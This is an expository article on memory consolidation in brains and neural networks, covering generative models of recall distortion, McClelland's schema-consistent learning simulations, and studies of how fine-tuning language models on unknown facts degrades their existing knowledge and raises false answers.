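Their model has two networks. One represents the hippocampus and stores an image after a single exposure. When it receives random noise, it produces one of its stored images, which serves as replay. The other represents the neocortex and learns from these replayed images. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (20 in the main simulations) and then rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. It also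 keeps these numbers close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that new values drawn from that distribution also produce sensible images.

Twenty numbers can't record every pixel, so the network has to rely on what the images have in common. After Spens and Burgess trained it on handwritten digits, its reconstructions of any one digit looked more alike than the originals. An oddly written 7 would tend to come back as a more ordinary one. A memory becomes more typical as it comes to depend more on this network.

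In a fuller version of the model, the hippocampal network stores in detail only the parts of a scene that the neocortical network predicts badly. Suppose someone sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest. The neocortical network predicts most of the scene from earlier forests but predicts the animal badly. The hippocampal network then stores the animal in detail, along with a compressed code for the rest. At recall, the neocortical network generates a typical forest from the code, and the stored animal is laid over it.

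False details enter a memory where the network's prediction was slightly wrong. If the real path was a little unusual, but not enough to exceed the threshold for storage, the person will remember a normal path. A higher threshold saves space but makes recall less accurate. Because the typical forest is part of the memory from the start, errors can appear immediately, as they do with word lists. When Spens and Burgess simulated those lists, the model often recalled the missing word, and more often for longer lists.

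The simulations show that this mechanism could produce the errors, but not that it does so in people. A heavily compressed autoencoder would probably drift towards typical images anyway. Spens and Burgess also didn't simulate how the hippocampal memory fades, or explain how the neocortical network could keep learning for years without overwriting what it had consolidated.

In June 2026 Spens and Burgess published a follow-up, *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model, Mistral 7B, represents the neocortex. The system reduces a short story to a single vector that captures its gist, and can add the phrases that are hardest to predict from the gist. The language model then rebuilds the story from the vector and any added phrases. One story says only that Jane overslept on her first day at a new job, arrived an hour late and made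 a poor impression. When the model rebuilt it from the gist alone, it added that she had trouble finding the building and got lost.

To simulate consolidation, they then fine-tuned the model on its own reconstructions of 500 stories. This trained invented details into the weights along with the true ones.

They also returned to "The War of the Ghosts". They trained copies of the model on 1,000 Wikipedia articles about one of five subjects, and then on the original tale. In retellings from the copy trained on sport, the men played football and the Egulac side won. In those from the copy trained on health, a doctor bandaged the wounded man. These are selected examples, and making the model's choice of words more random produced more such additions. But the retellings as a group also shifted towards the subject each copy was trained on, so the background knowledge did influence the errors.

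### Three reasons for a wrong answer

The follow-up also has good examples of three errors that are easy to confuse in language models. In one, Spens and Burgess asked the model, before training it on the stories, what a six-year-old called Ava had wanted to learn. It answered that she wanted to ride a bike, but in the story she wanted to swim. The model had no information about Ava and filled the gap with something typical of six-year-olds.

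The model also had no information about a man called Eric, but when asked what had happened to his wife, it replied that this wasn't in the story. When it suggested that Jane was late because of traffic, it added that this was a common reason. So a model that lacks a fact doesn't have to present a guess as the truth. The answer about Ava was wrong partly because the model answered at all, and training it to abstain could prevent such an error without teaching it anything about Ava.

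Later training can also damage a fact the model has already stored. After the model had learned Jane's story, training on other stories gradually degraded its memory of the story, until it wrote that Jane was saving up to buy a house. This error looks like an ordinary invention, and only the earlier tests show that the model had once learned the correct detail. The two causes can also combine, because the model may fill the gap left by damage with something typical.

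The pattern of people's errors can help distinguish forgetting from the influence of a schema. In *Flexible updating of dynamic knowledge structures*, Richter, Bays and colleagues (2019) showed 64 participants pictures placed around an invisible circle, with most pictures of a given category, such as animals, in the same quarter. Someone who had simply forgotten a position should answer anywhere on the circle, while someone relying on a schema should answer near the category's usual place. A statistical model fitted the results much better when it allowed for schema-based answers.

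The researchers also changed the usual location of one category. People who saw the change before they'd had a day to consolidate the first arrangement later drifted back towards the old location. Their errors came from bias towards old information rather than more forgetting. Similar bias could explain a language model's errors if its wrong answers are mostly the most common answers to that type of question, although a model that has lost a fact may give those answers too.

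### Hallucination or confabulation

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a language model's false statements should be called "confabulations" rather than "hallucinations". A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and language models don't perceive. A confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction that draws on existing knowledge and context, which describes the answer about Ava's bike well.

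In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They object that "confabulation" suggests a model does something unusual, filling a gap, only when it is wrong. In their view, a model predicts the next token in the same way whether the result is true or false. They therefore call its output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

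The objection is weaker than it looks, at least as an argument from human memory. In Spens and Burgess's model, one process also produces both accurate and false recall, and psychologists still find it useful to name the false cases. A better reason for caution is that the clinical comparison is poor. Patients who confabulate have usually lost an ability to select or check memories, and nothing comparable has happened to a language model that guesses about Ava. Inventing a bike for her is more like falsely remembering a telephone in the professor's office. Even that parallel is loose, because the people who remembered the telephone had been in the office, and Spens and Burgess say they are not claiming that language models mirror the brain.

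Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" more narrowly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They mean a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, so the model may give a different one when asked again. This definition is easy to test, but it excludes a model that says "ride a bike" every time, which is the case that most resembles the effect of a schema.

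## Why a neural network learns a fitting fact quickly and with little damage

The Edinburgh rats' fast learning was hard to reconcile with the 1995 theory, in which the neocortex learns slowly. In his 2013 reply, McClelland reused the small neural network with which he and his co-authors had demonstrated catastrophic interference in 1995. He left the network unchanged but taught it different new facts.

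### A network that knows eight living things

David Rumelhart introduced the network in 1990. It has one input unit for each of eight living things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, salmon and sunfish) and one for each of four relations ("isa", "is", "can" and "has"). To ask what a canary can do, the experimenter switches on "canary" and "can". Activity passes from the item unit to a layer of eight representation units, then combines with the signal from the relation unit in a layer of 15 hidden units. The hidden units feed 36 output units, each standing for a property. The output is correct if only "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" are active.

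The network starts with random weights and learns by back-propagation, as language models do. After each example, the algorithm compares the output with the correct answer, passes the error backwards through the connections and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. McClelland presented each of the 32 combinations of item and relation 1,000 times. In training of this kind, the network first separates plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one species from another. By the end, the robin and the canary produce similar patterns in the representation layer, and the later connections turn such patterns into the properties of birds. This organised knowledge is the network's schema.

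### A trout, a cardinal and a penguin

McClelland then used a spare input unit to teach the network what a new animal is and what it can do. The trout was a fish that swims, and the cardinal was a bird that flies. Neither had any distinguishing features, so both fitted the schema completely. The penguin was a bird that swims and doesn't fly, which is an unfamiliar combination of familiar features.

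When McClelland trained the network on the new animal alone, it learned the trout and the cardinal quickly, and its answers about the four animals it already knew hardly changed. Learning the penguin took many more presentations and damaged those answers considerably. When he interleaved the new examples with all 32 old ones, there was less damage but learning was slower, even for the trout and the cardinal, which fit what the network already knew and so left very little damage to prevent.

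McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) point out in *Integration of new information in memory* that the network could then also infer fish-like properties, such as gills, that no example had mentioned for the trout. This inference is right for a typical fish, but for an unusual one it would be the same sort of error as remembering a telephone that wasn't there in the professor's office.

A second simulation imitated the 2011 rat experiment on gene activity. In the consistent condition, the network trained on two examples about the trout or the cardinal and four about animals it had already learned. In the inconsistent condition, it trained on six examples about three invented things with impossible combinations of properties. One was both a plant and a fish, and could grow, move and sing. The network went through each set five times, to represent a single experience and a few replays.

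McClelland measured the error at the output units that mattered most, such as "fish" or "swim", on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is completely wrong. The average error fell from .81 to .47 for the consistent animals, but only from .862 to about .825 for the invented things. The drop was roughly nine times as large for the consistent animals, with the same learning rate and number of presentations.

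### Why the changes add up

The difference comes mainly from the connections between the new item's input unit and the representation layer. "A trout is a fish" and "a trout can swim" both produce errors that push these connections towards the pattern for the salmon and the sunfish. For the penguin, "is a bird" pushes its connections towards the pattern for the birds and "can swim" pushes them towards the pattern for the fish, so the two changes partly cancel.

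McClelland measured this cancelling by dividing the net change in these weights over all of training by the sum of the sizes of the changes after each presentation. A weight that rises by 0.1 five times has an efficiency of 1 by this measure, and one that rises by 0.1 and falls back again has an efficiency of 0. The efficiency was .93 in the consistent condition and .27 in the inconsistent one.

Agreement between the errors would not help much if the network also had to change everywhere else. McClelland tested whether it did by freezing every weight except those from the new item's input unit. Twenty rounds of training were then enough to bring every output for the trout closer to the right value than to the wrong one, and the cardinal gave a similar result. For the penguin and the invented things, at least one output was still not closer to the right value after 100 rounds. The network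 could learn the trout by linking it to a representation it already had, but for the penguin it had no representation that would produce both "bird" and "swim".

This also explains why learning about the trout does less damage than learning about the penguin. The connections from the trout's own input unit aren't used to answer questions about the salmon, so changing them can't affect those answers. All the later connections are shared. With the trout, most of the error is gone before the shared connections change much, though they do shift slightly towards treating similar animals as trout. With the penguin, a lot of error remains, so the shared connections change more, and the network drifts towards classing all the animals as birds and as able to swim.

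The invented plant-fish are not a very good model of the rats' new arena, because they conflict with what the network knows, whereas the rats had no map of the new arena for a flavour to conflict with. McClelland ran two further simulations that seem closer. One used an untrained network, and the other attached new input and output units to the trained network's inner layers. The examples were ordinary animals, so they were consistent with one another, but the representation connections still barely changed because the error had to travel back through small random weights and arrived weak and incoherent. So a network can be slow to learn a fact either because the errors conflict or because it lacks the structure to carry them to the right place.

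The brain probably doesn't learn by back-propagation, so McClelland also tried a simpler rule, in a network where five representation units compete to respond to a 5-by-5 grid. Only the winner learns, by an amount that depends on how active it is. After learning the five rows of the grid, the network was trained only on columns. The unfamiliar columns produced weak activity and therefore small weight changes, so the network still handled the rows well for a while. With more training, its weights came to suit the columns instead of the rows, although a network with more units might have kept both.

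### The shared part and the distinctive part of a fact

McClelland says that the trout and the cardinal may be among the easiest kinds of thing to learn, since the network only has to attach a new label to a familiar set of properties. Most new facts don't match familiar properties this closely, so in a 2020 paper McClelland and colleagues added a sparrowhawk to a network trained on eight species, including a sparrow and a hawk. The sparrowhawk was small like the sparrow and fierce like the hawk, and it had one feature of its own.

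They used a deep linear network, in which each unit simply adds up its weighted inputs. There are two layers of weights, W₁ from the input to the hidden units and W₂ from the hidden units to the output. For an input x, the hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. If e is the error at the output and λ is the learning rate, back-propagation changes the weights by

ΔW₂ = λ e hᵀ

ΔW₁ = λ (W₂ᵀe) xᵀ

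(The ᵀ swaps rows and columns.) The change to W₂ depends on h, which W₁ produces, and the change to W₁ depends on the error passed back through W₂. How fast each layer learns therefore depends on what the other already contains, and if one layer's weights are close to zero, the other's hardly change. This is why prior knowledge can speed up learning even in such a simple network.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues had worked out the exact course of learning in these networks. Their theory uses singular value decomposition to break the training data down into dimensions. Each dimension pairs a way of sorting the items with the properties that go with it. In the data on eight species, the two strongest dimensions hold the properties of an average animal and an average plant. The next ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers, and the weakest separate individual species.

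A dimension has a strength s, which is greater when it accounts for more of the data. The network's own version of it grows from a starting value a₀ along an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·E / (E + s/a₀ − 1), where E = exp(2st/τ)

Here t is training time and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. A strong dimension with s = 4 that starts near zero, at a₀ = 0.001, reaches half strength after about 1.04τ. A weak dimension with s = 1 takes 3.45τ from the same start. If the network has already learned a quarter of the strong dimension, so that a₀ = 1, that dimension reaches half strength after 0.14τ.

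The sparrowhawk has nine properties, and the network's squared error on it started at 9. McClelland and colleagues froze the output weights, so the network could learn only by linking the sparrowhawk to what it had already learned. The error fell to 2.5 in a small fraction of the time the rest of the learning would take, with no loss of accuracy on any other species. The network now gave the sparrowhawk the average properties of the two birds it already knew. Six of these properties belong to only one of the two birds, so the network set them at one half, and each contributed 0.25 to the error. The sparrowhawk's unique feature was still missing, which contributed 1.

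To remove the remaining 2.5, the network needs a new dimension that separates the sparrowhawk from the other birds. When McClelland and colleagues left all the weights free and trained on the sparrowhawk alone, the network learned it completely. But this training severely damaged what the network knew about the sparrow and the hawk and mildly damaged what it knew about the fish, while leaving its knowledge of the plants intact. Interleaving kept the damage small and temporary, and replaying mainly the other birds worked as well as replaying everything. The new dimension still took as long to appear as it would have if the network had learned all nine species from scratch, so prior knowledge had sped up only the learning of what the sparrowhawk shared with other birds.

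This limits how much good fit can help in teaching a fact, because the distinctive part is usually the reason for teaching it. A model can already guess, for example, that a new town has streets and a mayor. The result also suggests a more modest reading of the rat experiments. The new wells were right next to old ones, so the rats may only have had to associate a new flavour with a place they already knew. McClelland and colleagues suggest that wells in less familiar positions might need slower, interleaved learning.

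### Four kinds of novelty

In *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) extend this analysis to networks with any number of layers and ask which layers change. They start from the rule in the equations above. The gradient at a layer, which determines how its weights change, is the product of the activity coming from the input and the error coming back from the output. If either is zero, the layer's weights don't change.

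In a trained network, the activity passing forward and the error passing back can each fail to get through. In the paper's terms, an input is novel if it is at right angles to all the input directions the network has learned, so that activity dies out after the first layer. An outcome is novel if the error is at right angles to all the output directions the network has learned, so that the error never gets below the top layer. An item can have either kind of novelty, both or neither, which makes four pure types, though many real items are mixtures.

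As an example, a network with three layers of weights has learned a dimension of strength 8, spread evenly so that each layer doubles a familiar signal (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). The new input and its error both have length 1. The table shows the incoming activity multiplied by the returning error at each layer.

| New item | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
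| Familiar input, familiar outcome | 1 × 4 | 2 × 2 | 4 × 1 | 96 |
| Novel input, familiar outcome | 1 × 4 | 0 × 2 | 0 × 1 | 32 |
| Familiar input, novel outcome | 1 × 0 | 2 × 0 | 4 × 1 | 32 |
| Novel input, novel outcome | 1 × 0 | 0 × 0 | 0 × 1 | 0 |

The learning rate is the speed at which the loss falls, divided by the current loss. The loss is half the squared error and starts at ½. It falls at a speed equal to the sum of the squared gradients, so each active layer contributes 4² = 16, and dividing by ½ doubles the total. For a dimension of any strength s, the rate is 6s^(4/3) when both input and outcome are familiar, 2s^(4/3) when only one is, and 0 when neither is.

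The rats' task in the familiar arena matches the second row, because a new flavour led to a kind of place the rats already knew. In a new arena, both the flavour and the places were new, as in the last row. Bindra and Panwar illustrate this with a linear network that learns six flavour–place pairs and then replays new ones. With ordinary back-propagation, the network learned new pairs in the familiar arena after 4 to 8 replays, with little effect on the old pairs. In a new arena, it needed 378 to 662 replays in four runs and still hadn't learned the pairs after 2,000 replays in a fifth. The pairs in the new arena also severely disrupted the old ones.

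The size of this gap depends on a choice in the simulation. Before introducing the new pairs, Bindra and Panwar had the network rehearse the old ones at length, which also removed stray weights. Without that step, pairs in a new arena took 52 to 389 replays to learn. Bindra and Panwar did not fit the model to the rats' behaviour, and the model does not specify how many replays happen in a day.

A rate of exactly zero means the network is stuck at a point where the new item is still wrong but no small change to any single layer would help. In practice, tiny leftover weights let it escape. With three or more layers, the quick escapes disturb at least one old output, and the path that disturbs none is slow. In a three-layer network, halving the leftover weight on that path roughly doubles the time it takes. Bindra and Panwar see this as a reason for a brain to keep doubly novel events in a separate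 fast store, much as the complementary learning systems theory proposes. They also show that a coordinated change to all the layers would store the item without any damage, but gradient descent doesn't find that change quickly.

The sparrowhawk is partly familiar to the network and partly new. Its input is new, but most of its properties lie in directions the network already uses for birds, so the error dropped at once from 9 to 2.5. The rest is harder to learn because both the input and the output directions are new. But learning the easier part opens a route through the layers that the network can then use to learn the harder part, and the network also uses this route for the sparrow and the hawk.

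### How much damage each kind does

A novel input with a familiar outcome does no damage if only the bottom layer learns, but ordinary training changes all the layers. The table describes only the first moment of training. Once the bottom layer has changed a little, activity starts to reach the layers above, and they strengthen too. For three layers, Bindra and Panwar's formula implies that responses to old inputs with the same outcome grow by a fraction q², where q is the solution of q(1 + q²) = g, and g is the strength of the new association relative to the old one. These responses grow by about 1% if the new association is a tenth as strong as the old one, and by 47% if the two are equally strong.

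This is less alarming than it looks, because the old input still points to the right outcome and only the size of the response is wrong. The change counts as interference under a squared-error measure, but a rat choosing between wells might behave exactly as before. Memories that don't involve the same outcome are unaffected, just as the plants were unaffected by the sparrowhawk.

Bindra and Panwar prove that a linear network cannot learn a new response to a combination of familiar inputs without changing at least one old output. Teaching it "Milan is in Greece", for example, is meant to change its old answer about where Milan is. The table shows that such an item can also be the fastest to learn, because every layer contributes, so fast learning does not mean that a fact is harmless.

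They found a similar ordering in networks that classify photographs. They first trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on five classes of object. When they then taught it to swap labels among these classes, accuracy on the old classes fell by 30.4 percentage points, even when they trained only the part of the network where this did least harm. When they instead taught it to give old labels to images from unseen classes, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points under the same conditions.

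### When new inputs resemble old ones

The proof about familiar inputs also covers a new subject if its input is a blend of old inputs. No new animal in McClelland's simulations fits this description, because each had its own input unit, which shared no weights with any other. McClelland considered this a violation of a key principle of neural representation, because he thought the brain represents an item as a pattern over many units, most of which also take part in other patterns. He wrote that his results would hold with such patterns only if each new pattern used few units and was nearly at right angles to the old ones. He thought flavours might meet this condition, since the olfactory cortex seems to give each odour its own sparse code.

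Names in a language model mostly have overlapping representations, because the model builds them from tokens it has seen in other words. Invented towns such as Bergadena start out with representations much like those of real cities. When a linear network corrects its output for a new input by changing a single layer, its output for an old input moves in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two representations at that layer. If the representations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.7, the old output moves by 70% of the full correction. Teaching such a network that Bergadena is in Greece would also push its answer for Bergamo some way towards Greece.

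Whether that push does harm depends on the old fact. McClelland and colleagues note that learning transfers between similar inputs, which helps when the inputs share other properties and causes trouble when they need quite different outputs. If Bergamo really were in Greece, the same push would strengthen a correct answer.

McClelland varied how well the new facts fitted but kept the overlap of the inputs at zero, so his results show the effect of good fit only when the inputs don't overlap. They don't show that teaching a well-fitting fact about a familiar-looking name is safe. The linear theory gives some reason to expect that it isn't, because such a name engages the shared layers from the first step.

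Truly novel inputs may be rare outside the laboratory. Bindra and Panwar looked for them in a six-layer image network by measuring what share of each image's activity lay outside the directions that old images mostly used. At every layer, the share for images of unseen classes was within about three percentage points of the share for new images of old classes. The network had not been trained on horses, for example, but its training images contained similar edges, colours and textures. Even when they constructed images that were orthogonal to the old ones as a whole, small patches of the two still overlapped, and the overlap increased after the first layer.

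Restricting the learning to one layer can still reduce the damage, but it can also make the network generalise less well. Bindra and Panwar trained a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then taught it to give those labels to ten images of the digits 5 to 9. Training all the layers lowered accuracy on the old digits by a median of 23.8 percentage points, while training only the first layer lowered it by 0.7. However, the network gave the right label to only 48% of other images of the new digits when just the first layer was trained, compared with 59% when all the layers were.

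None of these experiments involved a language model, and some of the differences probably matter. McClelland's networks and the linear theory use squared error, which treats each property separately, so a network can learn that something swims without any direct pressure on "flies". A language model's probabilities for the next token must sum to 1, so raising the probability of "Greece" in a given context has to lower the probability of something else, often the old answer. But a language model's answers are almost always made of tokens it has produced many times before, so completely novel outcomes, and the standstill that comes with them, should be uncommon.

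Bindra and Panwar's theory did carry over to the ResNet-18, which is nonlinear and trains on probabilities. Before any new training, they used it to forecast how far the old answers would shift if each part of the network alone learned the new items. The forecasts correlated with the results at 0.94 on a logarithmic scale. They were less useful for choosing which layer to train over a longer run. When the six-layer network learned 20 small sets of images in a row, choosing a layer by forecast each time lowered accuracy on the old classes by a median of 21.8 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for training all the layers. Each choice looked best for the next set, but the small errors accumulated.

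## What happens when fine-tuning teaches facts a model does not know

In most experiments on pretrained language models, researchers sort real facts by whether the model already knows them, which is simpler than determining whether a new fact fits with what it knows. They then fine-tune the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and check how well it retains other facts it knew. Gekhman and colleagues established this approach in 2024, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions about people, places and works, such as "Where was [name] educated?"

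### Four grades of knowledge

Their sorting method, SliCK (sampling-based categorisation of knowledge), collects 170 answers for each question. Ten are greedy, meaning the model chooses the most probable token at every step, and the other 160 involve some randomness. The grade depends on which answers are right.

| Grade | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
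| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is right, but a random one sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so the method can miss correct answers that are worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that did not match and judged 90 of them wrong. Most of the other 10 were paraphrases.

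### Little harm early, much harm late

Every training set contained 6,142 questions. The share of unknown facts ranged from none to all across the sets, and within each set it was the same for all 12 relations, such as birthplace or record label. The test questions used the same relations but had different subjects and answers, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. About a third of the test questions were unknown to it from the start, so no version could score much above 67%.

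Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the training set), long enough for the model to learn every example. It learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest.

Because the size of the training set was fixed, a set with more unknown facts had fewer known ones, and this alone might have caused the drop in performance. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts and trained on the rest. This made almost no difference when performance peaked early in training, so the unknown facts had been neutral up to that point. Long training on known facts alone did little harm, but after 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did clearly worse than those trained on the reduced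 sets, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

They summarised the pattern with a linear regression over all the training sets and epochs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the corresponding fraction for unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy.

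When half the training set is unknown, a model that has learned all of the known half and none of the unknown half has K = 0.5 and U = 0, so its predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.55%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, the prediction is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. Learning the unknown half therefore lowers the prediction by 4.15 points, slightly more than the 3.65 points gained from learning the known half. In the actual half-unknown set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are a little over 2 points too low, but the predicted fall is almost the same size as the actual fall of 4.2 points.

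Accuracy held up when the researchers removed the unknown facts, which is better evidence than the coefficients that those facts caused the drop in accuracy. The model always learned the unknown facts late, so the coefficients could also reflect anything else that worsens with long training.

In another experiment, they kept the unknown questions in the half-unknown set but replaced each answer with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer about 40% of the test questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 61.8% both at the early peak and after 50 epochs. So the unknown questions didn't cause the same harm when the model didn't have to learn new answers to them.

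Accuracy also fell on relations that were absent from training. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places, for instance, could make it less accurate about who founded a company. The effect was smaller on the seven such relations tested. The coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the relations in training, and accuracy fell by at most 6 points, compared with up to 14.

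### The best-known facts are not the best training material

Because unknown facts may do harm, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the safest training set is one made up entirely of highly known facts. They compared sets that each contained a single grade of fact, plus one with the natural mixture. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly after training on each set.

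| Facts in the training set | All questions, early peak | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early peak | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

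Training on maybe-known facts worked best, mainly by improving accuracy on other maybe-known facts. At the early peak, that accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. A model probably needs training in producing answers it is uncertain about, which highly known facts don't provide.

A model trained only on unknown facts for 50 epochs got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong. Training on the natural mixture, in which about a third of the facts were unknown, did far less damage. The most alarming results therefore come from a training set few developers would use and from many more epochs than most would run.

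### A known fact is not a new fact that fits

The model's fast learning of known examples differs from the rats' one-trial learning, in which the pair of flavour and place was new to the rats. Before fine-tuning on "Who founded Science of Mind?", the model can already produce the answer, so it mostly has to learn to give it in the required format.

A schema-consistent fact is still new to the learner, so it usually counts as unknown in SliCK's terms. Most of the unknown facts in EntityQuestions loosely fit general patterns. For example, the fact that Benedict is in Hubbard County fits the pattern that places lie in counties. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared known facts with new facts that mostly fit such patterns, which tests the schema idea only indirectly. Their results do suggest that this loose fit is not enough to make a new fact safe when training goes on for long. They can't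 show whether facts that broke the pattern would have done more damage, because the study did not compare new facts that fit with new facts that don't.

Zucchet and colleagues' experiments on artificial biographies come closer, because every new person fits the schema perfectly. Each has the same six attributes as everyone else, with values from the same lists, and the sentences follow the same templates. The only new information is which values belong to which name.

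Their model was small, with 44 million parameters. It went through a plateau before it learned anything about individuals, and the length of that plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The researchers then trained a new model with the attention patterns of a copy that had already passed the plateau. These patterns determine which earlier words the model uses to predict the next one. The new model had no plateau. Before such patterns exist, the error signal from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the person's name. Similarly, McClelland's untrained network learned slowly because its error signal was weak and incoherent.

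As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also became falsely confident about people it had not seen in training. For these people, it put so much probability on particular wrong answers that it did worse than an ideal guesser based only on how common each answer is. It was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about, so its confidence gave some indication of what it had learned.

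Zucchet and colleagues took a model trained on biographies of 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the old people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Teaching it more new people at once made the collapse worse. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The model did retain some knowledge, since it still got some attributes right even when its average error had risen nearly to that of the ideal guesser.

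Further training on familiar people had no such effect. In another run, the model had seen 8,000 people often and 120,000 rarely, and it correctly predicted about half of the rarely seen people's attributes. Fine-tuning on the rarely seen people raised that figure to nearly 70% without a sudden drop. The new names, rather than fine-tuning itself, apparently caused the damage.

In the runs with a changing population, new people became easier to learn until the learning rate was very low. But the model also forgot earlier groups more severely over time, and it forgot much faster than it learned. If familiarity with the general pattern works like a schema, it speeds up learning without protecting the facts the model has already learned.

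Even when trained only on unknown facts, PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly at its early peak, which came after roughly 240 to 480 updates. The small model's old knowledge had already collapsed by that point, so the number of updates doesn't explain the difference. Model size and the variety of pretraining seem more likely explanations, though nobody has varied these while holding the rest of the set-up constant.

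### When a whole kind of fact is unknown

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated the effect of a fact being new to the model from the effects of other differences between facts. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and main subject of study. They first continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on biographies of 2,000 of them. The other 1,000 were therefore new to the model but otherwise like the first 2,000.

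They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs on questions about the four attributes. In the baseline, all the questions were about known people. When the researchers made all the questions on one attribute, such as university, about unknown people instead, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for other people it had known. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

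The researchers also replaced only some of the questions on one attribute, from 5% upwards, with questions about people the model did not know. In one version, they kept the remaining questions about known people in the training set. In the other, they deleted them, so that every question about universities, for example, was about someone unknown. Deleting them made the damage much worse, and even a few unknown questions then caused severe damage. A small number of new facts can therefore do a lot of harm if the model sees no familiar examples of the same kind.

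Gekhman and colleagues could not have seen this, because they spread the unknown facts evenly across their relations. For a developer, the overall share of unknown facts can be a poor guide to the risk. A training set with only 5% unknown facts might still contain one category, such as a company's new products, in which every fact is unknown.

The result also makes the early peak that Gekhman and colleagues found less reassuring, since three epochs were enough here to cause serious damage. One possible reason is that the model had learned about the known people only recently, in a short period of continued pretraining, and such facts may be easier to disturb than those it encountered throughout pretraining. However, Dang and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts from EntityQuestions, and they report checking their main findings on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

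### The 2026 reproduction

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on newer open models with a cleaner measure. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on other highly known facts kept out of training. Nearly every wrong answer on this test concerns a fact the model could produce before fine-tuning, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' overall scores also included questions the model had never been able to answer.

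In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, as the model got used to the question format. It then fell to 78% while the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of them. Without the unknown facts in the training set, accuracy did not fall and ended at about 96%.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. They ended at 85 to 86%, 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts. The gap for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 18 points, so the larger models did somewhat better.

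Losses were larger for less secure knowledge. On maybe-known facts, the two larger models fell 18 to 19 points, to 45% and 49%. A test that covers only a model's best-known facts will therefore understate how much the model has lost.

The pattern reversed for weakly known facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model initially got about 15 to 17% of these right. Training on highly known facts alone cut this to 4 or 5%, while training on the mixture with unknown facts left it at about 14%. This fits the earlier finding that highly known facts are not the best training material. A model trained only on facts it recalls easily may get worse at recalling harder ones, so even a training set without new facts can make some knowledge harder to recall.

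### Does a larger model help?

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sorted facts about locations into five grades by how often each model completed them correctly, and trained the models for one epoch. Their main score was the average accuracy on test facts from all five grades, weighted equally by grade.

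With 1,920 training examples, models did worst after training on facts they had never completed correctly. Llama-3-8B scored 45.5% after training on these facts, compared with 57.5% after training on facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time. For Llama-3-70B, the scores were 40.8% and 54.9%. As in the PaLM experiment, training on moderately familiar facts worked better than training on the best-known ones.

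The larger model was not clearly safer. After training on the least-known facts, the 70-billion-parameter model correctly answered 72% of the location questions it knew best, compared with 90% after training on the best-known facts. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 83% and 93%. On other topics, the gap was slightly smaller in the larger model.

Such gaps can overstate the harm, because training on familiar facts improved the comparison model. But Ye and colleagues also varied the amount of training and found a decline that doesn't depend on that comparison. After one pass through the data, Llama-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower when trained on 1,920 of the least-known facts than when trained on 240.

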